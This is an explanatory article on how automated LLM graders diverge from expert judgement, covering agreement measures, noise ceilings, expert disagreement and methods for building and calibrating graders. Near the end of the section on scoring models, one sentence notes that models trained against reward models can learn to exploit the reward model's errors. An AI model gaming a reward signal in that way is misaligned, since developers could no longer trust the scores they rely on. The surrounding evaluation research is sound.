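# Where automated AI evaluators diverge from expert judgement, and how to find those inputs

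## What does it mean for an automated evaluator to diverge from experts in a region of inputs?

An automated evaluator, or grader, is a program that scores or labels the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Many graders are LLM judges, which are large language models prompted or fine-tuned to apply a set of criteria. Developers use graders because expert judgement is slow and expensive. They collect expert verdicts on a limited number of examples (the reference set), check that the grader mostly reproduces them, and then use it to judge everything else. Divergence is any difference between the grader's verdict and the expert verdict it stands in for. It does the most harm when it clusters, because a grader can match experts well on average and still fail on one kind of input.

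*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used an automated evaluator to grade Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results. In September 2026, the team sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each question. One criterion, for example, is that the answer states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. The 3,474 usable overviews came with 41,180 criteria to check. The team had no clinical expertise and could not have graded that many by hand, so GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decided whether each overview met each criterion.

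The evidence for trusting GPT-4.1 comes from an older collection of model responses graded by physicians. On a random 3,000 of these, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians, who reached only 0.681 against one another. (Macro-F1 averages one score for how well a grader identifies "met" cases and one for "not met" cases, so that the more common label does not dominate.) This is reassuring for the inputs it covers, but the physicians had graded those responses against just 34 shared criteria. In the overview study, about 85% of the criteria (35,028 of 41,180) each applied to a single conversation. The validation does not show whether GPT-4.1 does better on such specific criteria, which can be easier to check, or worse.

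### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of cases on which the grader and the expert give the same label. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, an LLM judge and human raters both marked an answer correct in 61.2% of cases and both marked it incorrect in 27.1%, so accuracy was 88.3%.

Accuracy flatters a grader when one label is common, since two raters who nearly always answer "correct" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes that part. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label, then

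κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. In the legal example the judge accepted 62.1% of answers and the humans 72.0%, so p_e = 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 ≈ 0.553, and κ ≈ 0.74. The gap between the two measures can be much wider. Agnoli and colleagues also used a rule-based program to code the quality of web pages, and on one criterion it matched human coders on 86% of 29 pages with a κ of only 0.26, because most of the pages met the criterion.

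When evaluators give scores rather than labels, researchers often report a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how closely the grader's ordering of the items matches the expert's. If an expert gives three answers 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 and a grader gives them 1, 5 and 10, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though only one score matches. Other correlations can also stay high when a grader exaggerates the differences between items. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, an LLM judge correlated better with human evaluators than they did with one another, but it overrated the best models and underrated the worst.

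Coverage is the share of cases on which a user accepts the grader's verdict. When a verdict is doubtful, the user can escalate the case by sending it to an expert or a stronger grader. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of errors in machine-written bibliography entries, used fixed matching rules to settle 21,631 of 23,103 fields, a coverage of 93.6%, and escalated the other 1,472 to an LLM judge.

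AUROC measures how well the score used to choose cases for escalation separates the grader's errors from its correct verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct verdict, so random scores would give about 0.5. With two errors and three correct verdicts there are six pairs, and if the error scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

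### The conditional error rate

Accuracy and its relatives are all summaries over whatever inputs happened to be in the test. Underneath them lies the conditional error rate,

e(x) = P(grader's verdict ≠ expert's verdict | input = x),

the probability that grader and expert differ given input x, where x comprises the question, the output under judgement and the criterion. The error usually reported, one minus accuracy, is the average of e(x) over the test inputs. Nobody can estimate e(x) well for a single x, since an input typically gets one or two expert verdicts at most. In practice one estimates it for a region: a set of inputs that share describable features, or that lie close together in some representation. If region k makes up a share w_k of the inputs and has error rate e_k, the average error is the sum of w_k × e_k.

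An invented example shows how much the average can conceal. A grader and experts have both judged 1,000 items, most of them routine.

| Items | Number | Agreement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 96% | 36 |
| Unusual | 100 | 56% | 44 |
| All | 1,000 | 92% | 80 |

The developer can truthfully report 92% agreement, but more than half of the errors fall in the tenth of items that are unusual. The grader agrees with experts on only 56% of those items, which is little better than chance on a yes-or-no question. If unusual items grow to 40% of the inputs, agreement falls to 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 80%, although the grader has not changed. Such a change between the inputs a developer tested on and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift.

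If the developer can recognise the unusual items and escalate all of them, the grader still covers 90% of the original mix and agrees with experts on 96% of the accepted verdicts. But even when the region is known exactly, "unusual" as a flag for individual errors has an AUROC of only about 0.74, because 36 errors are among the routine items and the grader is right on 56 of the unusual ones. A small reference set also makes agreement within the region harder to estimate. With 100 expert verdicts instead of 1,000, about ten would concern unusual items, and agreement on six of those ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 31% to 83%.

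Real gaps can be larger than the one in the invented example. In the BibTeX study, a human annotator relabelled 521 of the fields that the LLM judge had handled. Agreement was 80.4% overall, 100% on publication years, and 5.1% on entry type (whether a record is a journal article, a conference paper and so on). A shift in the mix of inputs can also matter in practice. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether an LLM judge could replace a human reviewer. Measured against one expert's reference grades, the judge passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models. Good validation results on human-written solutions would therefore have misled a developer who planned to use the judge on model-written ones.

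There is a less obvious way for agreement to move. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study the situation of a small expert-labelled set beside a much larger set with judge labels only, and they give each region its own pair of judge error rates. Let θ_k be the share of outputs in region k that truly fail, TPR_k the share of true failures that the judge catches, and FPR_k the share of sound outputs that it wrongly fails. Then

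e_k = θ_k (1 − TPR_k) + (1 − θ_k) FPR_k.

In the statute example, the judge wrongly rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted and wrongly accepted about 3% of those that humans rejected. If both rates stayed the same while the system under test improved from 72% to 95% correct answers, agreement would drop from 88% to about 86%, because the judge makes more errors on correct answers and there would be more of them.

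### Unfamiliar, disputed or wrongly graded

An input can be unlike anything in the reference set, experts can disagree about it, and the grader can be wrong on it. Each of these sometimes occurs without the others, but they occur together often enough that people tend to treat unfamiliarity or expert disagreement as a sign of grader error.

Models often judge unfamiliar inputs correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubled the brightness of an image classifier's test images, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. The classifier still labelled about four in five of the brightened images correctly, and people would agree that a brightened picture of a cat shows a cat. Similarly, a grader that has never been given an answer in Portuguese may still check a date in one correctly.

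Experts can disagree about inputs that resemble the rest of the reference set. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined the 29,511 physician-graded cases behind HealthBench, all of which belong to the reference set, and found that physicians split on 22.5% of them. The split cases do not stand apart from the others. Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting nearby lists) predicted the splits no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.485. A split also does not imply that the grader made an error. About 94% of the cases had exactly two physicians, and when those two differ, any verdict agrees with one of them. Such splits limit how much agreement a grader can be expected to reach, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

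The entry-type failure in the BibTeX study shows that an evaluator can err on familiar inputs where experts have little reason to disagree. Every bibliography entry has a type, and a written guideline told the annotator to count related types as a partial match. The judge called the mismatches fabrications, which contradicted the guideline in 37 of 39 cases. Only one person did the relabelling, so the study did not measure how much experts would disagree. Guérin and colleagues report a clearer case of error on familiar inputs, in which one of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

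Guérin and colleagues tested the practical consequences of this distinction by simulating a perfect novelty detector, one that knows exactly which images come from outside the training distribution, on 27 datasets with two networks. Even when the outside images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. With brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. The networks were image classifiers, so the rates are a poor guide to LLM judges, but a novelty detector used with LLM judges can make the same two kinds of mistake.

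Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), already treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two related problems, but people still confuse them. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), argue that one popular family of methods wrongly equates unfamiliarity with high uncertainty, and another equates it with a large distance between internal features.

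### Random and systematic error

Random errors scatter a grader's scores around the expert's with no pattern, so they tend to average out over many items. If their standard deviation is ten points, the error in the average is about one point over 100 items and about a tenth of a point over 10,000. With yes-or-no labels, the errors cancel only if wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common. Systematic error leans in one direction or recurs on the same kind of input, and grading more items does not reduce it.

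Agnoli and colleagues ran into the systematic kind with a second grader, HallOumi, a classifier that checks whether a cited page supports a statement. It found support for 47.1% of 12,175 statements, with a 95% interval from 46.1% to 48.2%. Human coders checked 100 statements and agreed with HallOumi on 81, but in 16 of the 19 disagreements they saw support where HallOumi did not. HallOumi recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones, and a standard correction uses these rates to estimate the true share:

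(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 56.7%.

The corrected figure lies far outside the original interval. Running HallOumi on ten times as many statements would have narrowed that interval without reducing the ten-point error. The corrected figure has a wide interval of its own, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because it relies on 100 human judgements. The correction also assumes that HallOumi is equally strict in every region of inputs, and 100 judgements are too few to establish that.

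Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority vote improves accuracy only slightly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with a small model on deliberately tricky comparisons. Accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.482 with five, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Different judges also share mistakes, though to a lesser extent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that established methods of combining votes do not make up for shared mistakes.

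Systematic errors can also cancel across regions, which hides them in an overall average. A judge that scores strong systems too high and weak ones too low, like the one in *EuroExec*, may still get the mean score about right. A search can find a region of divergence only if the error e(x) varies with the input.

### Three ways to draw a region

The most direct way to define a region is by stated features, such as the language of an answer, the type of field, or whether a person or a model wrote the text. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a multicultural benchmark of riddles, groups answers by community and finds that agreement between LLM judges and people ranges from κ = 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Such regions are easy to explain and test if someone thinks of the feature. Differences between them need careful interpretation, though, because human annotators in the same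 study also agreed with one another more in some communities than in others.

Defining regions by closeness in an embedding requires no such foresight. This method represents each input as a list of numbers, then groups nearby inputs or marks those far from every judged example. But closeness in topic or wording may have little to do with the grader's mistakes, just as it had nothing to do with the physicians' disagreements.

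A learned error score predicts where the grader will be wrong. A developer takes cases with both a grader verdict and an expert verdict, trains a second model to predict where the two differ, and defines the region as all inputs that score above some threshold. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) used a similar method earlier, applying a simple linear classifier to an image network's internal activations to separate inputs that the network got wrong from those it got right. This approach needs known errors to learn from, and a good grader makes few. The invented reference set above contains only 80 among its 1,000 expert verdicts. The resulting region also applies to only one grader. Yang and colleagues found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets, so a developer who replaces the judge has to map the new judge's errors.

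## What is the standard when experts disagree with one another?

The conditional error rate compares a grader's verdict with a single expert verdict, but there are often several. When one expert passes an answer that another fails, the grader's measured error depends on which expert the developer asked.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose that on a yes-or-no question each expert independently gives the consensus answer with probability q. Two experts agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². With q = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. A grader that always gives the consensus answer agrees with a single expert 90% of the time. This is the noise ceiling, the highest expected agreement any grader can reach, because nobody can predict which expert will depart from the consensus on which item. A grader that agrees with a single expert 86% of the time matches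 the consensus on 95% of items if its mistakes are independent of the experts', since 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

Developers usually know how often experts agree with one another, but that rate alone does not determine the ceiling, which is the highest rate at which an evaluator could agree with a single expert. Two experts would agree 82% of the time if each independently had a 90% chance of giving the majority verdict on every item, and the ceiling would then be 90%. They would also agree 82% of the time if experts were unanimous on 64% of items and evenly split on the other 36%, but the ceiling would then be only 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82%. In general, if two experts agree at rate A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. In HealthBench, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so treating every case as having two physicians gives A = 77.5% and a ceiling between 77.5% and about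 87%. Two or three verdicts per item often cannot narrow this range, but four can. In the 82% example, four experts would split two against two on about 5% of items in the first situation and 13.5% in the second.

The calculation also assumes that grader and experts err independently. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how shared errors can inflate a classifier's score. Suppose the human labels match the true answer on 90% of items. A perfect classifier then scores 90% against those labels, but so can a classifier that is right on only 80% of items, if it repeats all the human mistakes and adds its own on a further 10% of items.

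### Majority vote or one expert at a time

Researchers commonly score the grader against the majority vote of several experts. This rewards a grader for matching the most common answer, however narrow the majority. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always answers "yes" to items on which 60% of people would say yes. It agrees with 60% of individual verdicts, but with 64.8% of majority votes among three people and 68.3% among five, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. They recommend scoring the grader against each rater separately and averaging the scores, which rewards it in proportion to the share of people who agree with it.

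The two methods can rank graders differently. In this invented example, 95% of experts agree on each of 50 clear items and 55% on each of 50 contested ones.

| Grader | Clear items matching the majority | Contested items matching the majority | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 90% | 66% |
| B | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 80% | 73% |

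Grader A scores higher than Grader B when both are measured against the experts' majority vote, but nearly every expert would notice A's ten mistakes. B disagrees with the majority on 20 items, and 45% of experts would side with it on those. When graders are compared with single experts instead, the highest possible agreement is 75%, and B comes close to that.

Resnick and colleagues argue that the score a developer should prefer depends on whether a true answer exists and whether obvious mistakes are worse than borderline ones. If there is no true answer, or if obvious mistakes are worse, they favour scoring against one rater at a time. If someone can eventually observe the true answer, such as a biopsy result, it should replace the human labels altogether. In the remaining cases, a true answer exists but can't be observed, and every mistake does the same harm. For these cases, they prove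 that no panel size is reliably right, and that a panel of three can rank two classifiers wrongly when a single rater ranks them correctly. They consider such cases uncommon, but graders may meet them more often, for instance when checking a factual claim that nobody can verify.

Both methods discard information if the grader can output a probability. Suppose 60% of experts would pass an item, and two graders give "pass" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99. Both graders return the same verdict, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Cross-entropy can, because it averages −log of the probability that the grader gave to each expert's actual label. Lower is better, and the first grader scores about 0.67 and the second about 1.85. Cross-entropy compares the grader with the full distribution of expert labels, so a grader scores better if it predicts how divided the experts are as well as which side is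 larger.

### Is the grader as good as another expert?

A score still does not settle whether to use the grader, since the alternative is usually a person who is also imperfect. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare a classifier with panels of human raters. They simulate panels of different sizes, combine each panel's labels, and score the result against other raters in the same way as the classifier. The classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the panel outscores it. In the example with q = 0.9, one expert agrees with another 82% of the time, a majority of three agrees with a further expert 87.8% of the time, and a majority of five 89.3%. A grader at 86% therefore does better than one expert but worse than a panel of three. The panel can also come from a different group, so a developer could measure how many crowd workers a grader is equivalent to when experts set the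 standard. Combining the panel's labels poorly lowers the panel's score and inflates the grader's rater equivalence.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three annotators and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, compare how well the LLM and that annotator each agree with the remaining annotators.
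2. Compute the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share exceeds the annotator's share minus an allowance ε, which stands for the extra cost of human work.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

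Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. An LLM that loses to an expert on 25% of items and beats the expert on only 10% trails by 15 points. That is within the 0.2 allowance, so with enough items the LLM can still win the comparison. Passing therefore means that the LLM is an acceptable substitute at its price, even if it is less accurate than an expert.

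With models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, at least one LLM passed on nine of ten datasets with some prompting method. On images of skin lesions, however, all the LLMs tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who wants to find where LLMs diverge from experts therefore has to run the test separately on each kind of input.

The test also requires identifiable annotators, and in its standard form the same people should label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the LLM's label, and checks how far agreement within the panel falls, using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. The LLM passes if resampling shows that disagreement grows by less than 10%. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 71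 of 201 combinations passed with chain-of-thought prompting, and 95 passed when each LLM used its best prompting method. One image dataset has independent correct labels, which allows a check on the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

High disagreement among people makes the earlier test harder to pass, because inconsistent annotators make it difficult to show that anyone agrees with them better than anyone else. It makes the later test easier to pass, because that test's margin grows with human disagreement. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass the later test once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it below 0.2. Above that level, human agreement does not determine whether an LLM passes. Every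 LLM passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews with agreement of 0.72, and every one failed on a dataset about loneliness with agreement of 0.90.

Both tests favour the consensus even though they use individual labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels the majority vote is the best possible judge under their test. In the *AltRA-Test* experiments, 49 of the 71 passing combinations raised agreement within the panel. Favouring the consensus suits a developer who wants one answer per item, but it is a defect if experts belong to different schools, since a grader can pass by following only the larger school. Omar and colleagues propose testing each group separately in that situation, or using a stricter variant that also fails an LLM for making the panel too uniform.

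The choice of standard often makes little difference to which judge comes out best. Calderon and colleagues measured the probability that an LLM does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. On categorical tasks, this ranked the LLMs almost exactly as accuracy against the majority vote did. The exception was ratings of summaries, where GPT-4o had the highest correlation with people, at 0.54, but a probability of only 0.48. The much weaker Mistral model had a correlation of 0.12 and the highest probability, 0.62. They attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. When most summaries get the same score, a judge can stay close to the annotators by giving that score, even if it orders the summaries badly.

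### Disagreement and ignorance

There are two reasons to be unsure what an expert will say about an item. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement among experts, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what the experts would say, and more labels do remove it. If p is the share of experts who would answer "yes", the variance of a single expert's verdict splits into the two parts:

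Var(verdict) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. A forecaster would give "yes" a 50% chance if experts were known to be evenly divided on an item, or if they all agreed but nobody knew which way. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first case and entirely epistemic in the second. If every value of p is equally likely before any labels are collected, the epistemic part is 0.05 out of a total of 0.25 after one "yes" and one "no". After ten of each, it is about 0.01, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is disagreement among experts.

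The error rate also divides into an unavoidable part and a part that the grader adds. If the grader gives the answer that most experts prefer, e(x) equals the minority share, min(p, 1 − p). If it gives the other answer, e(x) rises by |1 − 2p|. Suppose 90% of experts would pass an answer and the grader fails it. Its error rate is 90%, of which 10 points are unavoidable and 80 are added by the grader. If only 55% would pass it, the error rate is 55%, and the grader adds just 10 points. A grader adds error only when it misjudges what most experts would say, so epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, can indicate a fault in the grader. Some models estimate the two separately.

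How much disagreement is unavoidable depends on the instructions. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) asked people whether answers about natural hazards contained specific details that the retrieved sources supported. When an answer discussed several hazards, some annotators considered only the hazard in the question and others accepted any. A clearer instruction might have resolved this split, which more labels would only have confirmed. Another answer mentioned effects over the "next 30–50 years", a timeline that the sources did not contain. The annotators marked it as supported and the model Qwen marked it as unsupported. The written guideline allowed "yes" only for timelines that a source supports, so Qwen's label was better justified, although it counts as a mismatch with the annotators.

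A rubric can also permit several correct ratings of the same item, a case Guerdan and colleagues (2025) address. If 70% of experts choose "yes" and 30% choose "no", the two groups may think each other wrong, or all the experts may accept both answers and have picked one because the form allowed only one. A grader that answers "no" disagrees with 70% of the experts' labels either way, but in the second case every expert would accept its answer. The labels are the same in both cases, so a developer can only tell the cases apart by asking experts for every rating they would accept.

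### Do graders fail where experts disagree?

If automated graders failed mostly on items that divide experts, expert disagreement would help locate those failures. *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from binary reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. Language models had performed three tasks, which were suggesting names for functions, summarising functions, and tidying up decompiled code. Three of the paper's co-authors, each with over three years' experience in the field, scored 411 outputs per task from 1 to 5. They discussed and re-scored any output if their scores differed by at least two points. Nine LLMs then scored the same 1,233 outputs.

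The average LLM score differed from the final human score by at least two points on 149 outputs. The experts had initially differed from one another by at least two points on 253. Only 23 outputs were in both groups, against about 31 expected if the two were unrelated, or 28 after allowing for differences between the tasks. Chance could explain the shortfall, but there is no sign that expert disagreement helps identify large LLM errors. A developer who sent all 253 disputed outputs for review would have checked 21% of the total and found 15% of the 149 large LLM errors, slightly worse than choosing at random. Summaries caused the most disputes among experts (105) and the fewest large LLM errors (18).

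Part of the low overlap follows from the definitions. Experts mostly disagreed about outputs of medium quality. If such an output gets a final score of 3, the LLM average can be two points away only if all nine judges give it a 1 or all nine give it a 5. The study was therefore unlikely to find large errors on these outputs, though smaller ones may be common.

The experts also had information that the judges lacked. They could consult the original source code, while the judges' prompts contained the decompiled code and the output to be scored. Shang and colleagues inspected 100 of the 149 cases and found three main patterns:

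- In 34%, the decompiled code contained no helpful clues, such as text strings or calls to known libraries, and the judges had to guess.
- In 14%, the judges needed context from elsewhere in the program.
- In 12%, they rewarded fluent output that the code did not support.

Experts who had the source code could settle many of the cases in the first two groups, so they had little reason to disagree.

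*SCORE* points the other way. Ten annotators, whom the paper does not describe as experts, labelled answers to 50 questions, with two annotators per question. Shomee and colleagues write that many mismatches between people and LLM evaluators fall on questions where the annotators also disagree, but they give no count. Some of this overlap is automatic. They compared each evaluator with both annotators separately, so wherever the two differed, the evaluator had to mismatch at least one of them. The agreement figures make it possible to work out the highest score any evaluator could have reached:

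| Detail | Annotators agree | Highest possible | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 92% | 96% | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 93% | 77% | 73% |
| Timeline | 52% | 76% | 45% | 40% |
| Intensity | 78% | 89% | 75% | 59% |

The evaluators did worst on timelines, where people disagreed most. Forced mismatches explain only part of this, because GPT-4o scored 31 points below the highest possible score on timelines but only 8 points below it on hazards. People and models both seem to have struggled with vague timelines, perhaps because they had to interpret the same unclear evidence. These results are weak support for a general rule, since they cover only 50 questions and four kinds of detail.

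The studies therefore differ in ways that would produce opposite results even if their graders were equally good. Shang and colleagues compared an average of nine judges with a reconciled score and counted only large gaps, whereas Shomee and colleagues counted every mismatch with every annotator. Neither team reports separate rates, for items where experts agree and items where they disagree, of how often a grader gives an answer that most experts would reject. Comparing those rates would distinguish the grader's faults from the experts' disagreements.

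## How is a cheap grader built from expert judgements, and how far does it carry over?

Once a developer has decided whose verdicts count, they can turn the reference set into a grader in four common ways. The developer can put expert verdicts into a prompt, fine-tune a language model on them, train a separate scoring model, or leave an existing judge unchanged and fit a small correction to its outputs. These methods need very different numbers of expert verdicts. They also change the underlying model to different degrees, which affects how the grader behaves on inputs the experts never judged.

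### Prompting with a rubric and graded examples

The cheapest method does not change the model's weights, and a few dozen expert grades can be enough to start. The developer writes the experts' criteria into a prompt as a rubric, adds a few outputs with the experts' grades, and asks a general-purpose LLM to grade new outputs. The developer then tests this judge on other expert-graded examples, reads the cases where it differs from the experts, and revises the rubric to address them.

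An LLM can also rewrite the rubric. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from comments that experts wrote on passages of text, and has a model predict those comments using the current rubric. A second model then receives each predicted comment, the real one, and the criteria that led to the prediction. It adds a criterion where the expert raised a concern that the rubric doesn't cover, splits criteria that are too broad, clarifies when a criterion applies, and merges duplicates.

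Without expert verdicts, this kind of revision can lead LLM judges to read a rubric more uniformly without bringing their reading closer to the experts'. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a version that used no human labels and rewrote only the parts of a rubric on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with expert ratings, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, including the physician verdicts behind HealthBench, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

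Adding graded examples to the prompt can raise or lower a grader's accuracy. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by adding two to four randomly chosen examples. On a set of human-labelled comparisons, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.7%, but GPT-4's fell from 75.8% to 64.9%. A developer therefore has to check the effect of the examples on each model.

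### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until it reproduces the verdicts by itself. Huang and colleagues describe three steps. The developer first collects instructions, responses and evaluations, then sets a fixed prompt template for either scoring one response or choosing the better of two. Finally, the developer trains an open model to produce the evaluation, sometimes with an explanation, from the instruction and the responses.

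Training a grader usually takes thousands of verdicts, more than most experts can supply, so developers often get them from a stronger model. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 tasks, took answers from 11 language models, and had GPT-4 score the answers in pairs and explain its scores. They used 100,000 tasks for training and 5,000 for validation. Their judges agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, which they compare favourably with a maximum of 82% agreement among people on another benchmark.

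That comparison is weak evidence of how well the judges match people. If a judge matches GPT-4 on 90% of yes-or-no questions and GPT-4 matches the experts on 80%, the judge could match the experts on anything from 70% to 90%, depending on whether its disagreements with GPT-4 add new mistakes or correct GPT-4's. The team re-annotated the validation examples by hand, but the training verdicts came from GPT-4, so a judge that learned them perfectly would also learn GPT-4's disagreements with experts.

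Fine-tuned judges can also come to depend on the format of their training examples. JudgeLM tended to favour whichever answer came first, and training it on each pair in both orders reduced this bias. Judges trained without a reference answer to compare against did poorly when given one, and judges trained with one did poorly without it. Training on a mix of both kinds of example eased the problem.

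### Training a scoring model

A scoring model outputs only a number. To build one, a developer takes a pretrained language model, which already turns text into lists of numbers, and trains a small network on top to convert those lists into a score.

If experts have given scores, the developer can train the model by regression, which minimises the average squared difference between its scores and the experts'. COMET, a widely used metric for machine translation, is trained this way. It represents the source text, the machine translation and a human reference translation as three lists of numbers, and predicts the expert score from these and their combinations. Regression treats all scores as if they were on the same scale, which causes problems when some experts are harsher than others. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, 2024)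 found training on raw scores very unstable for this reason, so they first rescaled each annotator's scores to a common average and spread. The reference set must therefore record who gave each score.

If experts have instead said which of two outputs is better, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a score r and sets the probability that an expert prefers A to B at

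P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The training loss for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. If r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is about 0.37 if the expert chose A and 1.17 if the expert chose B. Training widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the gradient with respect to the gap is about twice as large (0.69 against 0.31).

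The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Bradley-Terry scores can therefore rank two answers without showing whether either is acceptable. The number of experts who judge each pair also matters. If three experts in four prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives A a probability of 75%. If the reference set contains only one verdict on the pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in favour of the preferred answer, and a flexible model can give that answer a probability near 100% even when experts are divided. Developers use this loss to build reward models, which are then used to train other models, and those models can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

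### Correcting a fixed judge

The remaining method leaves the judge unchanged and corrects for its bias. The developer runs the judge on the reference set and fits a small model, called a calibrator, that predicts the expert verdict from the judge's outputs.

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, asked an LLM nine questions about each conversation between a person and an information-seeking assistant, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. They recorded the probability the LLM gave to each possible answer and trained a small neural network to predict human ratings from these probabilities. Part of the network is shared across all raters and part is specific to each, so it can learn that one rater is stricter than another. The network predicted overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4 with a root-mean-square error below 0.5, about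 half that of the uncorrected judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead fits a statistical model of the gap between human and LLM ratings, using a small number of human labels.

If a calibrator adjusts only a single score, turning every 9 into a 7 and every 6 into a 5, the judge's scores may move closer to the experts', but the items stay in the same order. A calibrator that uses nine answers about each item can also change the order, for instance by giving more weight to citations than the judge did.

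More inputs to the grader also require more labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared ways to combine the outputs of seven LLM judges. One option is a table that stores the average human verdict for every pattern of outputs. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, so 200 labels would average fewer than two per pattern. A weighted sum needs only about eight numbers, but it misses cases where the meaning of one judge's output depends on the others. Simple methods such as the weighted sum had the lower squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of the 20. The table did better on artificial data in which the correct verdict depended on six judges jointly, where its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the patterns.

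### Why each job needs its own examples

Whichever method a developer chooses, they need expert-judged examples for several purposes. Training examples set the model's weights or go into the prompt. Calibration examples fit the correction or set a pass mark. A developer choosing between several prompts or models needs examples for that too. Test examples are used only to measure how well the finished grader agrees with experts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), which fits a correction to a fixed judge, keeps its calibration and test sets strictly separate. In their work on judge panels, Zhu and colleagues go further, using separate blocks of labels for ordering the judges, fitting the calibrators, choosing among them and testing the result.

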